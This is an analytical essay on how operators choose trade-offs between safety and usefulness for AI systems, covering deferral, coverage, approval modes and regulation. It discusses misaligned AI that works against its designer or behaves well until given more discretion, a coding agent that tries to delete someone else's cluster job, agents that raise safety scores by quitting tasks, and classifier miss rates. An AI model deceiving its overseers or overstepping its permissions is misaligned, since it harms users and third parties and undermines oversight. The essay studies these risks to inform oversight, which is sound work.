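The price rule minimises a weighted sum of errors and deferrals, and weighted sums can't reach every point on every front. The three undominated settings from the first section show why. A has harm 1 and usefulness 30, B has harm 4 and usefulness 45, and D has harm 6 and usefulness 80. Suppose an operator scores each setting as usefulness minus λ times harm:

- B beats A only if 45 − 4λ > 30 − λ, so λ must be below 5.
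- B beats D only if 45 − 4λ > 80 − 6λ, so λ must be above 17.5.

No λ satisfies both. As λ rises past 10, the choice jumps from D to A. B lies in a dent in the front, on the worse side of the line between A and D. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes an interface for exploring such trade-offs, calls points like B unsupported. If the whole front curves inward, optimizing a weighted sum can select only its two ends, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows. Conversely, *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) restates a theorem that if the attainable outcomes, together with everything worse than them, form a convex set, each point on the front is optimal for some choice of weights.

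A limit on harm can select B, because B is the most useful setting with harm of 4 or less. Chebyshev scalarisation can also select B, by minimising the largest weighted shortfall instead of the sum. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) uses this method because it can recover the whole front, including the dents. If the shortfalls are harm, multiplied by 13, and the number of tasks left undone out of 100, the largest is 70 for A, 55 for B and 78 for D, so the method selects B.

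If the operator can mix A and D at random, B is no longer on the front, so missing it doesn't matter. Missing B can matter when the operator has to choose a single point, such as when a company can afford to train and maintain only one model.

### What a better model does to coverage

Suppose a new model halves every error rate in the smooth example without changing the ranking. The marginal error rate becomes 0.15u², the joint risk 0.05c³, and the selective risk 0.05c². The operator started at 50% coverage and keeps the same rule.

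| | Coverage | Selective risk | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| New model, same selective-risk limit | 70.7% | 2.5% | 1.77% |
| New model, same price | 70.7% | 2.5% | 1.77% |
| New model, same joint-risk budget | 63.0% | 2.0% | 1.25% |
| New model, same coverage | 50% | 1.25% | 0.625% |

Under the selective-risk limit, the better model makes 41% more unreviewed errors. Whenever the limit α is binding, on this smooth curve or any other, joint risk equals α times coverage, so any improvement that raises coverage raises unreviewed errors in the same proportion. The price rule gives the same result here only because the marginal error rate on this curve is always three times the average.

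Unreviewed errors stop increasing once the system handles every case. With the 2.5% limit, that happens when the model's error rates fall to a quarter of their original level. Unreviewed errors peak there at 2.5% of all cases, double the starting level, and return to 1.25% only when the error rates fall to an eighth of their original level.

These figures leave out the errors that people make on deferred cases. When coverage rises from 50% to 70.7%, about 21 of every 100 cases move from reviewers to the system. If reviewers get 5% of cases wrong, team risk falls from 3.75% to 3.23%, even though the system makes more errors. If they never err, team risk rises from 1.25% to 1.77%. A system at its selective-risk limit, α, adds an average of α errors for each case it takes over, so team risk falls only if people's error rate on those cases is above α. This assumes that the lighter workload doesn't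 change their accuracy on the rest. Team risk also counts reviewer and system mistakes equally, although one system fault can affect thousands of cases before anyone notices.

An operator can prevent coverage from growing automatically by tying the budget to the model's overall error rate. In their system of debating language models, Wang and colleagues set each task's budget as a multiple of the error rate after the final round of debate. They do this for a different reason, which is that a single budget for all tasks would be loose on an easy one such as ARC-Challenge and strict on a hard one such as MuSR. In the smooth example, a budget of one eighth of the overall error rate falls from 1.25% to 0.625% with the new model. Coverage stays at 50%, and the whole improvement goes toward reducing errors.

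Wang and colleagues choose the multiple that gives the most automation while keeping the measured rate of wrong actions to at most a tenth of the budget. They search budgets up to five times the final error rate, so the budget can be higher than the error rate from acting on every case. Such a budget rules out very little by itself, and it is mostly the cautious lower bounds that limit errors.

Real improvements are also rarely uniform. If the new model were better only on the 20% of cases with the lowest confidence, the operating points at 50% coverage would not move.

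### An AI that may be working against its user

The discussion so far has assumed that harm comes from ordinary mistakes. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) instead considers a designer who doesn't know whether an AI shares their goals.

In the model, the AI helps decide which patients receive a treatment. The designer's payoff is 1 for treating a patient who benefits, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. For each group of patients, the designer knows the share p who would benefit but not which ones they are. The AI knows how its inputs relate to treatment success. It is either aligned and maximises this payoff, or misaligned and minimises it.

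The designer sets a treatment rate, which fixes how many patients in each group get the treatment, and the AI chooses which ones. The designer can also limit the AI's inputs, which restricts how well it can tell patients apart. For example, a lower bound of one third means that at least a third of the patients in any set the AI can single out would benefit from the treatment.

Every combination of controls has a best-case payoff, when the AI is aligned and the unknown facts are as favourable as possible, and a worst-case payoff, when the AI is misaligned and those facts are as unfavourable as possible. Fudenberg and Liang call the undominated pairs of payoffs the risk–reward frontier.

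In one of Fudenberg and Liang's examples, p is 4/9 and the inputs are unrestricted. If the designer fully relies on the AI, it treats 4/9 of the patients. An aligned AI picks exactly those who benefit, for a payoff of 4/9. A misaligned AI picks only patients who don't benefit, for a payoff of −4/9. Treating nobody gives a payoff of 0 in both cases. Lower treatment rates fall on the straight line between these two points. They prove that with unrestricted inputs, the frontier is always a straight line from full distrust to full reliance. Along it, each extra unit of best-case gain adds one unit of worst-case loss.

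If the designer gives weight η to the worst case and 1 − η to the best case, full reliance is worth

η(−4/9) + (1 − η)(4/9) = (4/9)(1 − 2η).

This is positive only when η is below 1/2. A designer with η slightly below 1/2 relies on the AI completely, while one with η slightly above 1/2 doesn't use it at all. Limiting the treatment rate reduces the exposure but doesn't change the exchange rate.

Restricting the inputs does change the trade-off. With a lower bound of one third and a treatment rate of 1/6, an aligned AI still treats only patients who benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. A misaligned AI has to treat a group in which a third benefit, for a payoff of −1/18. The best-case gain is now three times the worst-case loss. With full reliance on the AI, a designer with η = 5/8 would get −1/9 if the inputs were unrestricted, but gets 1/36 with the restriction.

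The best restrictions limit how well the inputs identify either patients who would benefit or patients who wouldn't, but not both. If fewer than half of a group would benefit, the designer should let the inputs identify clear beneficiaries but limit how well they identify patients who wouldn't benefit. If more than half would benefit, the designer should do the reverse.

### When delegation is all-or-nothing

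For a group with p below 1/2, solving the model for the best input limits gives a treated share of

1 − √(2η(1 − p)),

as long as this lies between 0 and p. Outside that range, the share is 0 or p. For p = 4/9, the result is as follows:

| Weight on the worst case (η) | Share treated, unrestricted inputs | Share treated, best input limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 44% |
| 0.45 | 44% | 29% |
| 0.625 | 0% | 17% |
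| 0.75 | 0% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

With the best limits, the designer withdraws discretion gradually, so the sudden switch at 1/2 happens only when the designer can't restrict the inputs. The designer must also weigh the two payoffs linearly, as with the price rule on the straight front. A designer who instead refused any worst-case payoff below −0.2 would treat 20% of the group, even with unrestricted inputs.

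Delegation becomes even more gradual with several groups. Fudenberg and Liang keep the first group, aged 18–39, at p = 4/9 and add patients aged 40–75, of whom 70% would benefit (p = 0.7), and patients over 75, of whom 10% would (p = 0.1). The designer should rely on the AI longest for the group whose p is closest to 1/2, because input limits give the most protection there. With the best limits, reliance ends at η = 0.56 for the oldest group, 0.71 for the middle one and 0.90 for the youngest. If the input limits are fixed instead, the frontier consists of straight segments that meet at kinks, where the designer starts relying on the AI for another group.

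For software agents, tools and types of task could serve as these groups. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task and tool. An agent might need approval before making a payment but search files freely, pausing for human review only when it finds sensitive data.

The assumption about inputs is the hardest to meet in practice, because the designer has to guarantee a limit on how much the inputs reveal without knowing how they relate to the outcome. This guarantee is hardest to give for an AI that finds patterns people miss. Fudenberg and Liang treat the limits as free choices and leave deriving them from real data to later work.

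The analysis also assumes that the AI is either perfectly aligned or perfectly adversarial. If the worst realistic AI picked patients at random, full reliance in the 4/9 group would have a worst-case payoff of about −0.05 instead of −0.44, and the designer would rely on the AI up to η = 0.9, even with unrestricted inputs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that people routinely delegate to others whose values differ from their own, and looks for the conditions under which an AI is aligned enough for a given task. Fudenberg and Liang leave open whether partial alignment would bend the line.

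The model also covers only one round of decisions. Over many rounds, the designer could start by delegating a little and learn from the outcomes. That would help less against an AI that behaved well until it had more discretion.

### A nearly straight front for trained agents

The best-known straight front for language-model agents is in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026). The tests used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave out a detail. For example, one user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin without giving the new dose. Another language model scores the agent's safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

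Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of agent runs, teaching them to prefer the higher-scoring run in each pair. Some models were trained on safety scores, some on helpfulness scores, some on one and then the other, and some on the average of both. On one task, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose of 1,500 mg before training and scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

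The table gives the results for Phi 4, the largest of the four models, at the stronger of two training settings. The scores are averages over Plaut's two evaluators. The table also includes GPT-5, which Plaut didn't train, for comparison, though its scores cover all 144 tasks, not just the half held out for testing.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 before training | 1.54 | 2.44 |
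| Trained on helpfulness | 1.55 | 2.55 |
| Trained on safety | 2.66 | 1.66 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.39 | 1.98 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.40 | 2.02 |
| Both at once | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| GPT-5 | 2.45 | 2.58 |

Across the four models, about 84% of the safety gained in the first round of training remained after a second round of training on helpfulness. Plaut compared each trained model with its original and found that the changes in safety and helpfulness fell close to a downward line, which accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). R² was 0.75 for a variant of the training that adjusted more parameters.

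gentic.news' *The Persistence Paradox* (2026) described an earlier version of the work as finding a "linear Pareto frontier". Plaut's August 2026 revision calls the result a negative linear correlation, which is more accurate. The points include dominated models. For Phi 4, training on both scores at once did worse on safety and on helpfulness than training on one after the other.

### Is the straight line a law?

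GPT-5 is well above the line, with roughly the safety of the safety-trained versions of Phi 4 and the helpfulness of the version trained on helpfulness. The two scores were also almost unrelated (R² = 0.01) in the agent runs that Plaut used for training, so the scoring itself doesn't force a trade-off. The best behaviour is to gather information with the available tools and then act safely, which typically scores 3 on both.

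The line may come from the way training changed the agents. Acting at once typically scores 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. Refusing outright scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and offering the user clear options scores 3 and 2. If an agent acts at once on some tasks and stops on the rest, its average scores lie on a straight line between those of the two behaviours, just as they do for a random mixture of two settings. Training would therefore produce a straight line if it mainly changed how often the agent stopped. Phi 4 lost about 0.7 points of helpfulness for each point of safety it gained from safety training. That would fit a mixture of offering options, which loses at most 0.5 points of helpfulness per point of safety, and refusing, which loses at least 1. Plaut doesn't offer a mechanism, so this explanation is a guess.

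There may also have been too little data for training to produce a better result. Only 2,093 to 3,580 training pairs favoured runs that did well on the combined score, compared with more than 10,000 for either score alone. Plaut tested one training method and one benchmark, and none of the four models was near the state of the art.

A measured front depends on the training method as well as the model. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) reports a better trade-off from training selected attention heads and removing conflicts between the safety and usefulness updates than from training the full model. The study measured general language-model performance, not the behaviour of agents.

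The definition of helpfulness matters too. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru, Plaut and colleagues (2025) used the same 144 tasks and changed only the prompt, telling agents to quit when they couldn't rule out harm or lacked information. Across 12 models, safety rose by an average of 0.40 points and helpfulness fell by only 0.03, which makes the front look almost flat.

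Claude 4 Sonnet's safety rose from 1.01 to 2.22 while its helpfulness fell only from 1.05 to 1.03, even though it quit 72% of the tasks. An agent can quit that often with so little loss in helpfulness only if quitting can earn points or the score was already low, and both seem to be true here. Under its instructions, the evaluator accepted a clear explanation of why the agent couldn't finish. Plaut later judged that ToolEmu's original helpfulness instructions essentially measured whether the agent had completed the task safely, and removed every mention of safety from them. The two studies also used different models, and one relied on prompting while the other relied on training, so the metric can't explain the whole difference between their results. For instance, GPT-4o lost 0.31 points of helpfulness under the same prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B never quit.

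*LCO* (2026), a study of safety constraints for agents, goes further in combining the two scores. Its evaluator counts a responsible refusal as helpful and gives at most 2 points out of 10 to an agent that breaks a safety rule to finish the task. An unsafe agent therefore can't score well on helpfulness, so the scoring definition itself removes much of the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

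*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether an agent can tell when to stop or has only become less willing to act. It scores matched pairs of tasks, and the agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the task where it should act and abstains on the other. Always acting and always refusing both score 0%. An agent that acts at random with probability q gets a pair right with probability q(1 − q), so moving along the line of random mixtures between those two policies can't raise the expected score above 25%.

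Even a small bend in a straight front can change which level of autonomy gets the highest weighted score. On a straight front, an extreme scores highest unless the weight exactly matches the slope. In Phi 4's results, the model trained on helpfulness and then safety scored about 0.15 points higher on helpfulness than the straight line between the two versions trained on a single score would give at the same safety. An operator who valued a point of safety at between about 0.6 and 1.4 points of helpfulness would prefer that model to both extremes. That gain is small enough to be noise, and it would take more test tasks to tell whether a moderate choice is better.

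## Who picks the point, and whose costs count?

Two people can agree on every error rate on a curve and still want different operating points, because they disagree about how bad an error is. Take the smooth example, where the marginal error rate at coverage u is 0.3u², and suppose a correct review costs 1 unit. Someone who puts the cost of an unreviewed error at k units should raise coverage until k × 0.3c² = 1, which gives

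c = √(1/(0.3k)).

Coverage is 0.58 at an error cost of 10 and 0.29 at an error cost of 40. The table gives the costs per 100 cases at both points and at a compromise between them.

| Coverage | Reviews | Unreviewed errors | Total cost if an error costs 10 | Total cost if an error costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 42.3 | 1.92 | 61.5 | 119.2 |
| 37% | 63.5 | 0.49 | 68.4 | 83.0 |
| 29% | 71.1 | 0.24 | 73.5 | 80.8 |

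Operating at the first party's preferred point raises the second party's cost 38 units above its minimum, while operating at the second's preferred point raises the first's by only 12. The compromise point, which minimises the sum of the two costs, is much closer to the cautious end.

### Who pays for an error

Often the two numbers measure the cost of the same error but count different people's losses. Suppose each unreviewed error costs 40 units, of which the company running the system pays 10 and people outside it pay 30. The company also pays for the reviews, so it picks 58% coverage. Compared with 29% coverage, this saves the company 12 units per 100 cases and costs the people outside it about 50.

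A fine of 30 units per error would bring the company's choice back to 29%. If only one error in three were detected, the fine would have to be 90 units.

At least five parties have something at stake:

| Party | What it gains from more autonomy | What it loses from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the AI | A product that customers find faster | Customers, reputation, sometimes a fine |
| Deployer, such as an employer | Staff time | Damage to its own systems, claims from customers |
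| User | Fewer interruptions | Lost work |
| Reviewer | Fewer cases, though harder ones | Blame for whatever they approved |
| Third parties | Perhaps a cheaper service | Leaked data, or a wrong decision about them |

Third parties usually have no say in the operating point. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical case involving Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A user told the agent to "cancel my job", and it searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to someone else, who would have lost the work without seeing a permission prompt.

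The opposite bias is also possible. A hospital manager who takes the blame for every machine error, but whose budget doesn't cover the radiologists' hours, has a reason to defer every case to them.

### A model of developers' choices

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes how an AI developer might choose a point when other people care more about safety than it does. In the model, the developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Someone who wants more safety can therefore either improve the technology, so that the developer gains more safety for each unit of usefulness it gives up, or persuade the developer to give up more usefulness, which Redwood Research calls increasing the safety budget.

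In the smooth example, a developer that sends 30% of cases to reviewers has 70% coverage and a joint risk of 3.4%. Halving every error rate would cut the joint risk to 1.7%. Without that improvement, the developer would have to send 44% of cases to reviewers to reach the same risk. This assumes the developer keeps coverage at 70%, whereas the price rule would use the improvement to increase usefulness.

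Redwood Research gives two reasons why a developer might behave as the model assumes. The first is that a reasonable developer, one that shares the outsider's values and beliefs, may be in a hurry because it fears that a less careful competitor will catch up. Such a developer would devote more resources to safety as its lead grew, if each further gain in speed was worth less to it. Redwood Research expects this effect to be weak in practice because advances spread between companies.

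The second is limited political will. The developer disagrees with the outsider, perhaps about how likely the AI is to be misaligned, but will make concessions up to some total cost. Employees who could threaten to quit are the clearest example. They can ask for the concessions that give the most safety for that cost, and they work closely enough with the company to check that it follows through.

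The meaning of the two axes varies. Safety can mean the chance that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe, and usefulness the chance that nobody else causes one. Usefulness can also mean speed, in which case a safety measure might reduce usefulness as much as a 20% slowdown in all the developer's work would.

The model assumes that developers adopt whichever measures reduce the most risk per unit of cost, and the post is mostly about when it fails. A company under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will adopt the measures that satisfy those people. Outside risk assessors have to focus on what they can justify to their audience, so the company will focus on that too. Laws have to name measures in advance, in a form that inspectors can verify and lobbyists can't easily weaken. In such cases there is no general safety budget to increase, and Redwood Research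 recommends judging each proposal by how hard it would be to get the company to adopt it. That depends on the cost to the company and on how easily others can understand the request and check compliance.

A legal limit on the total risk of an AI takeover would restore efficient choices, since the company could meet it in whatever way cost least. Redwood Research thinks such a law is implausible because it expects companies to impose risks of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, and a government that believed those figures would do something much more drastic. If a company did certify that it was under a legal threshold, the post's author would almost certainly doubt the company's assessment before the threshold.

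One reader of the post asked why an outsider should want a bigger safety budget. If safety and usefulness both measure catastrophes avoided, a unit of one is worth a unit of the other, so a perfectly reasonable developer already makes the right trade and pushing it further would do harm. In the smooth example, if everyone counts an error as 10 units, pressure that cuts coverage from 58% to 29% raises everyone's cost from 61.5 to 73.5. The reader answered that the leading companies aren't perfectly reasonable and create more risk by acting than they prevent. That could change, for example if a developer kept people in the loop long after handing over to AI became safer.

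The logic seems right to me, but it makes the whole dispute depend on how bad an error is, which the parties disagree about. The model is most useful for comparing safety measures once someone has settled that question.

### Levels of autonomy and who would certify them

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, classifies agents by what is left for the user to do rather than by coverage.

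| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, while the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, removes obstacles and signs off consequential actions |
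| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and can switch the agent off |

The essay treats the level of autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability. Developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but low agency.

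An agent's level therefore does not determine its coverage. One level 4 agent might ask for approval on 1% of its actions and another on 60%, which are very different operating points. According to the essay, a level 4 agent that needs only one simple approval to start earning money on its own has risks close to those of a level 5 agent.

The essay proposes autonomy certificates, which would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Unlike the statistical certificates in earlier sections, they have no risk limit or failure probability. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. A third party, such as a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would run private tests and issue the certificate if the agent passed. A new tool or setting would invalidate the certificate, and the developer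 would have to apply again, with a quicker review for minor changes.

To find an agent's level, the tester would first run it on a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate reached a threshold T on all the main tasks, the agent would count as level 5. Otherwise, the tester would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reached T.

Under this test, an agent that never asks for help and usually fails would get a low level because it would need a lot of help to reach T, even though its design gives the user hardly any control. Raising T would also lower an agent's level without changing the agent. How often an agent stops to ask, and what it does when nobody answers, would be a better basis for deciding what it may do.

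### How users set approval modes

Coding agents provide the best data on how much autonomy people choose when they can set it themselves. Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files, and users could switch these prompts off. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people used this option. According to Blockchain News, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and this rose to above 40% by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

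The extra interruptions suggest that many people switched from checking each action to watching the work and intervening. They don't show that people intervened soon enough, and an interruption can't undo a deletion. The users who reached 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, since people who disliked the agent would have stopped using it.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that, among the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across new model releases, so better models can't be the only cause. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the shift may be people adjusting the product to what they already wanted.

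By the summer, manual approval was close to a formality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Almost half of command-line users had written a rule that allowed some commands without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. This suggests that people still exercise judgement when the question is worth their attention, though they may simply have disliked the plans.

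Anthropic also tested the reviewers directly by hiring 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replacing one permission prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user, stopped 937 (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so having them review the commands it approved would have added very little protection.

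The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them more careless. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Those sessions weren't randomised, so people may have chosen manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic also sells the product and designed the studies. Still, the gap in the controlled test is so large that I doubt these objections could reverse it for the typical user.

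The answer may be different for users who carefully check each action. Anthropic's earlier post acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for them, and both posts recommend human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

### The vendor's default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, which changed the operating point for users who had never chosen a default. Users who had already set a different default kept it, and administrators could set one for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first.

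The classifier has its own operating point, and Anthropic published figures for two. A fast first filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones in a set of real cases where the agent had overreached. Anthropic deployed the version that adds a slower second check, which cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

Whether that was the better choice depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much they cost. If d is the share of actions that are dangerous, the second check is worth having as long as

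cost of a miss / cost of a needless block < 0.081(1 − d) / (0.104d).

The limit is about 780 if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and about 7,800 if one in 10,000 is. A needless block usually means only a retry, while a miss might wipe a production database, so reasonable people could disagree about whether the cost ratio is above or below the limit. Neither post gives d or the cost ratio. The 17% also comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 30%.

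### Which outside rules fix a point

The EU AI Act names who is responsible but mostly leaves the choice of operating point to makers and deployers. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them, override their output and stop them. The oversight must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Neither article sets a maximum error rate or a minimum share of cases for review, and a company could comply on paper with reviewers who approve 97% of what they see. The Act does require makers to help overseers stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much.

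One provision goes further for high-risk systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. That sets coverage to zero, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. Article 15 requires makers to disclose in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy.

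Medical-device approval can come closer to fixing an operating point. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading them. The supporting trial had endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the software scored 87.2% and 90.7%. It gave a usable result for about 96% of patients. The endpoints limit both kinds of error, but a maker whose product exceeds them can still accept more of one kind to reduce the other. The trial also did not establish that the true sensitivity was above 85%, because the 95% confidence interval went down to 81.8%.

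Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft for the company's own models, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules to finish it. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported that the 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027.

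Under a strict ranking, no amount of finished work can make up for a loss of control, so no finite cost ratio describes the ranking. It determines what a model should do when it meets a rule, but not how often the model should stop and ask, so operators at 29% and 58% coverage could both comply with it.

### Outside review of a developer's own limits

For the most capable models, the developer often writes the threshold, measures the model against it and decides whether the result is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two of the company's thresholds since the previous report, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings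 from "very low" to "low". The blogger also points out that Anthropic missed a gap in one of its classifiers for eleven months, which shows that a system's actual operating point can differ from the one the company chose.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed these reports. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave a best guess that the misalignment risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If the reviewers are right, a more capable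 model with the same safeguards could pose a much higher risk.

In its October *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster.

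These reviews make public a judgement about the operating point and can embarrass a company into moving it, but METR can't set the point itself. Outsiders also have to trust someone for part of the argument, in this case METR instead of Anthropic.

### Central limits or user choice

The argument for letting users choose their own operating point is that errors hurt some of them more than others. Suppose half of the users count an error as a loss of 10 units and half as a loss of 40, and all of them bear their own losses. The best single setting is 37% coverage, with an average loss of 75.7 units per 100 cases. If everyone picks their own best point, the average falls to 71.1. If they all drift to 58% coverage because the prompts annoy them, it rises to 90.4. Letting users choose helps here only if they choose reasonably well, and the approval data give little reason to expect that when they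 choose through hundreds of small prompts.

Letting users choose also doesn't protect third parties. A user who bears only 10 of the 40 units of harm from an error will choose badly for everyone else, even with perfect attention. This is a reason to set a central limit on actions whose damage falls on others or can't be reversed, and to leave the rest to the user. Applying that limit requires some knowledge of the setting, since deleting a folder may be trivial on one machine and ruinous on another.

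Claude Code already has a version of this mix. In auto mode, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, whatever the user says, and organisations can add their own prohibitions. The rule protects against inattention, which seems to be the more common problem, but a user who has decided to take the risk can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

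### What a chooser would have to publish

For others to check a choice of operating point, they would need to know:

- what counts as a case and as an error, and how the chooser weighted serious errors;
- the coverage in actual use, and the error rates at that setting and at neighbouring ones, with the number of cases behind each figure;
- the marginal error rate at the cutoff;
- the rule and the cost ratio, limit or budget behind the choice, and whether the chooser fixed it before or after seeing the curve;
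- how often the people who take the deferred cases get them right, on the screen and at the workload they will really have;
- who can change the setting, who has changed it, and how many users still have the default;
- which evidence the chooser has withheld, and who outside the company has seen it.

The marginal error rate is the most useful figure for judging the choice of operating point. If a correct review costs 1 unit, the inverse of the marginal error rate is the cost that the chooser has assigned to an error, even if nobody wrote it down. At 58% coverage the marginal rate is 10%, which implies a cost of 10 units per error, and a person who would suffer the errors can say whether that is too low. Someone who saw only the selective risk of 3.3% would calculate a cost of 30 units and think the operator three times as careful as it is.

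Some of this information would help attackers, who could tune their inputs to an exact threshold, and some would help competitors. Coverage, marginal error rate and cost ratio reveal much less than the threshold or the classifier's rules, so a company could publish those three and show the rest to an auditor.
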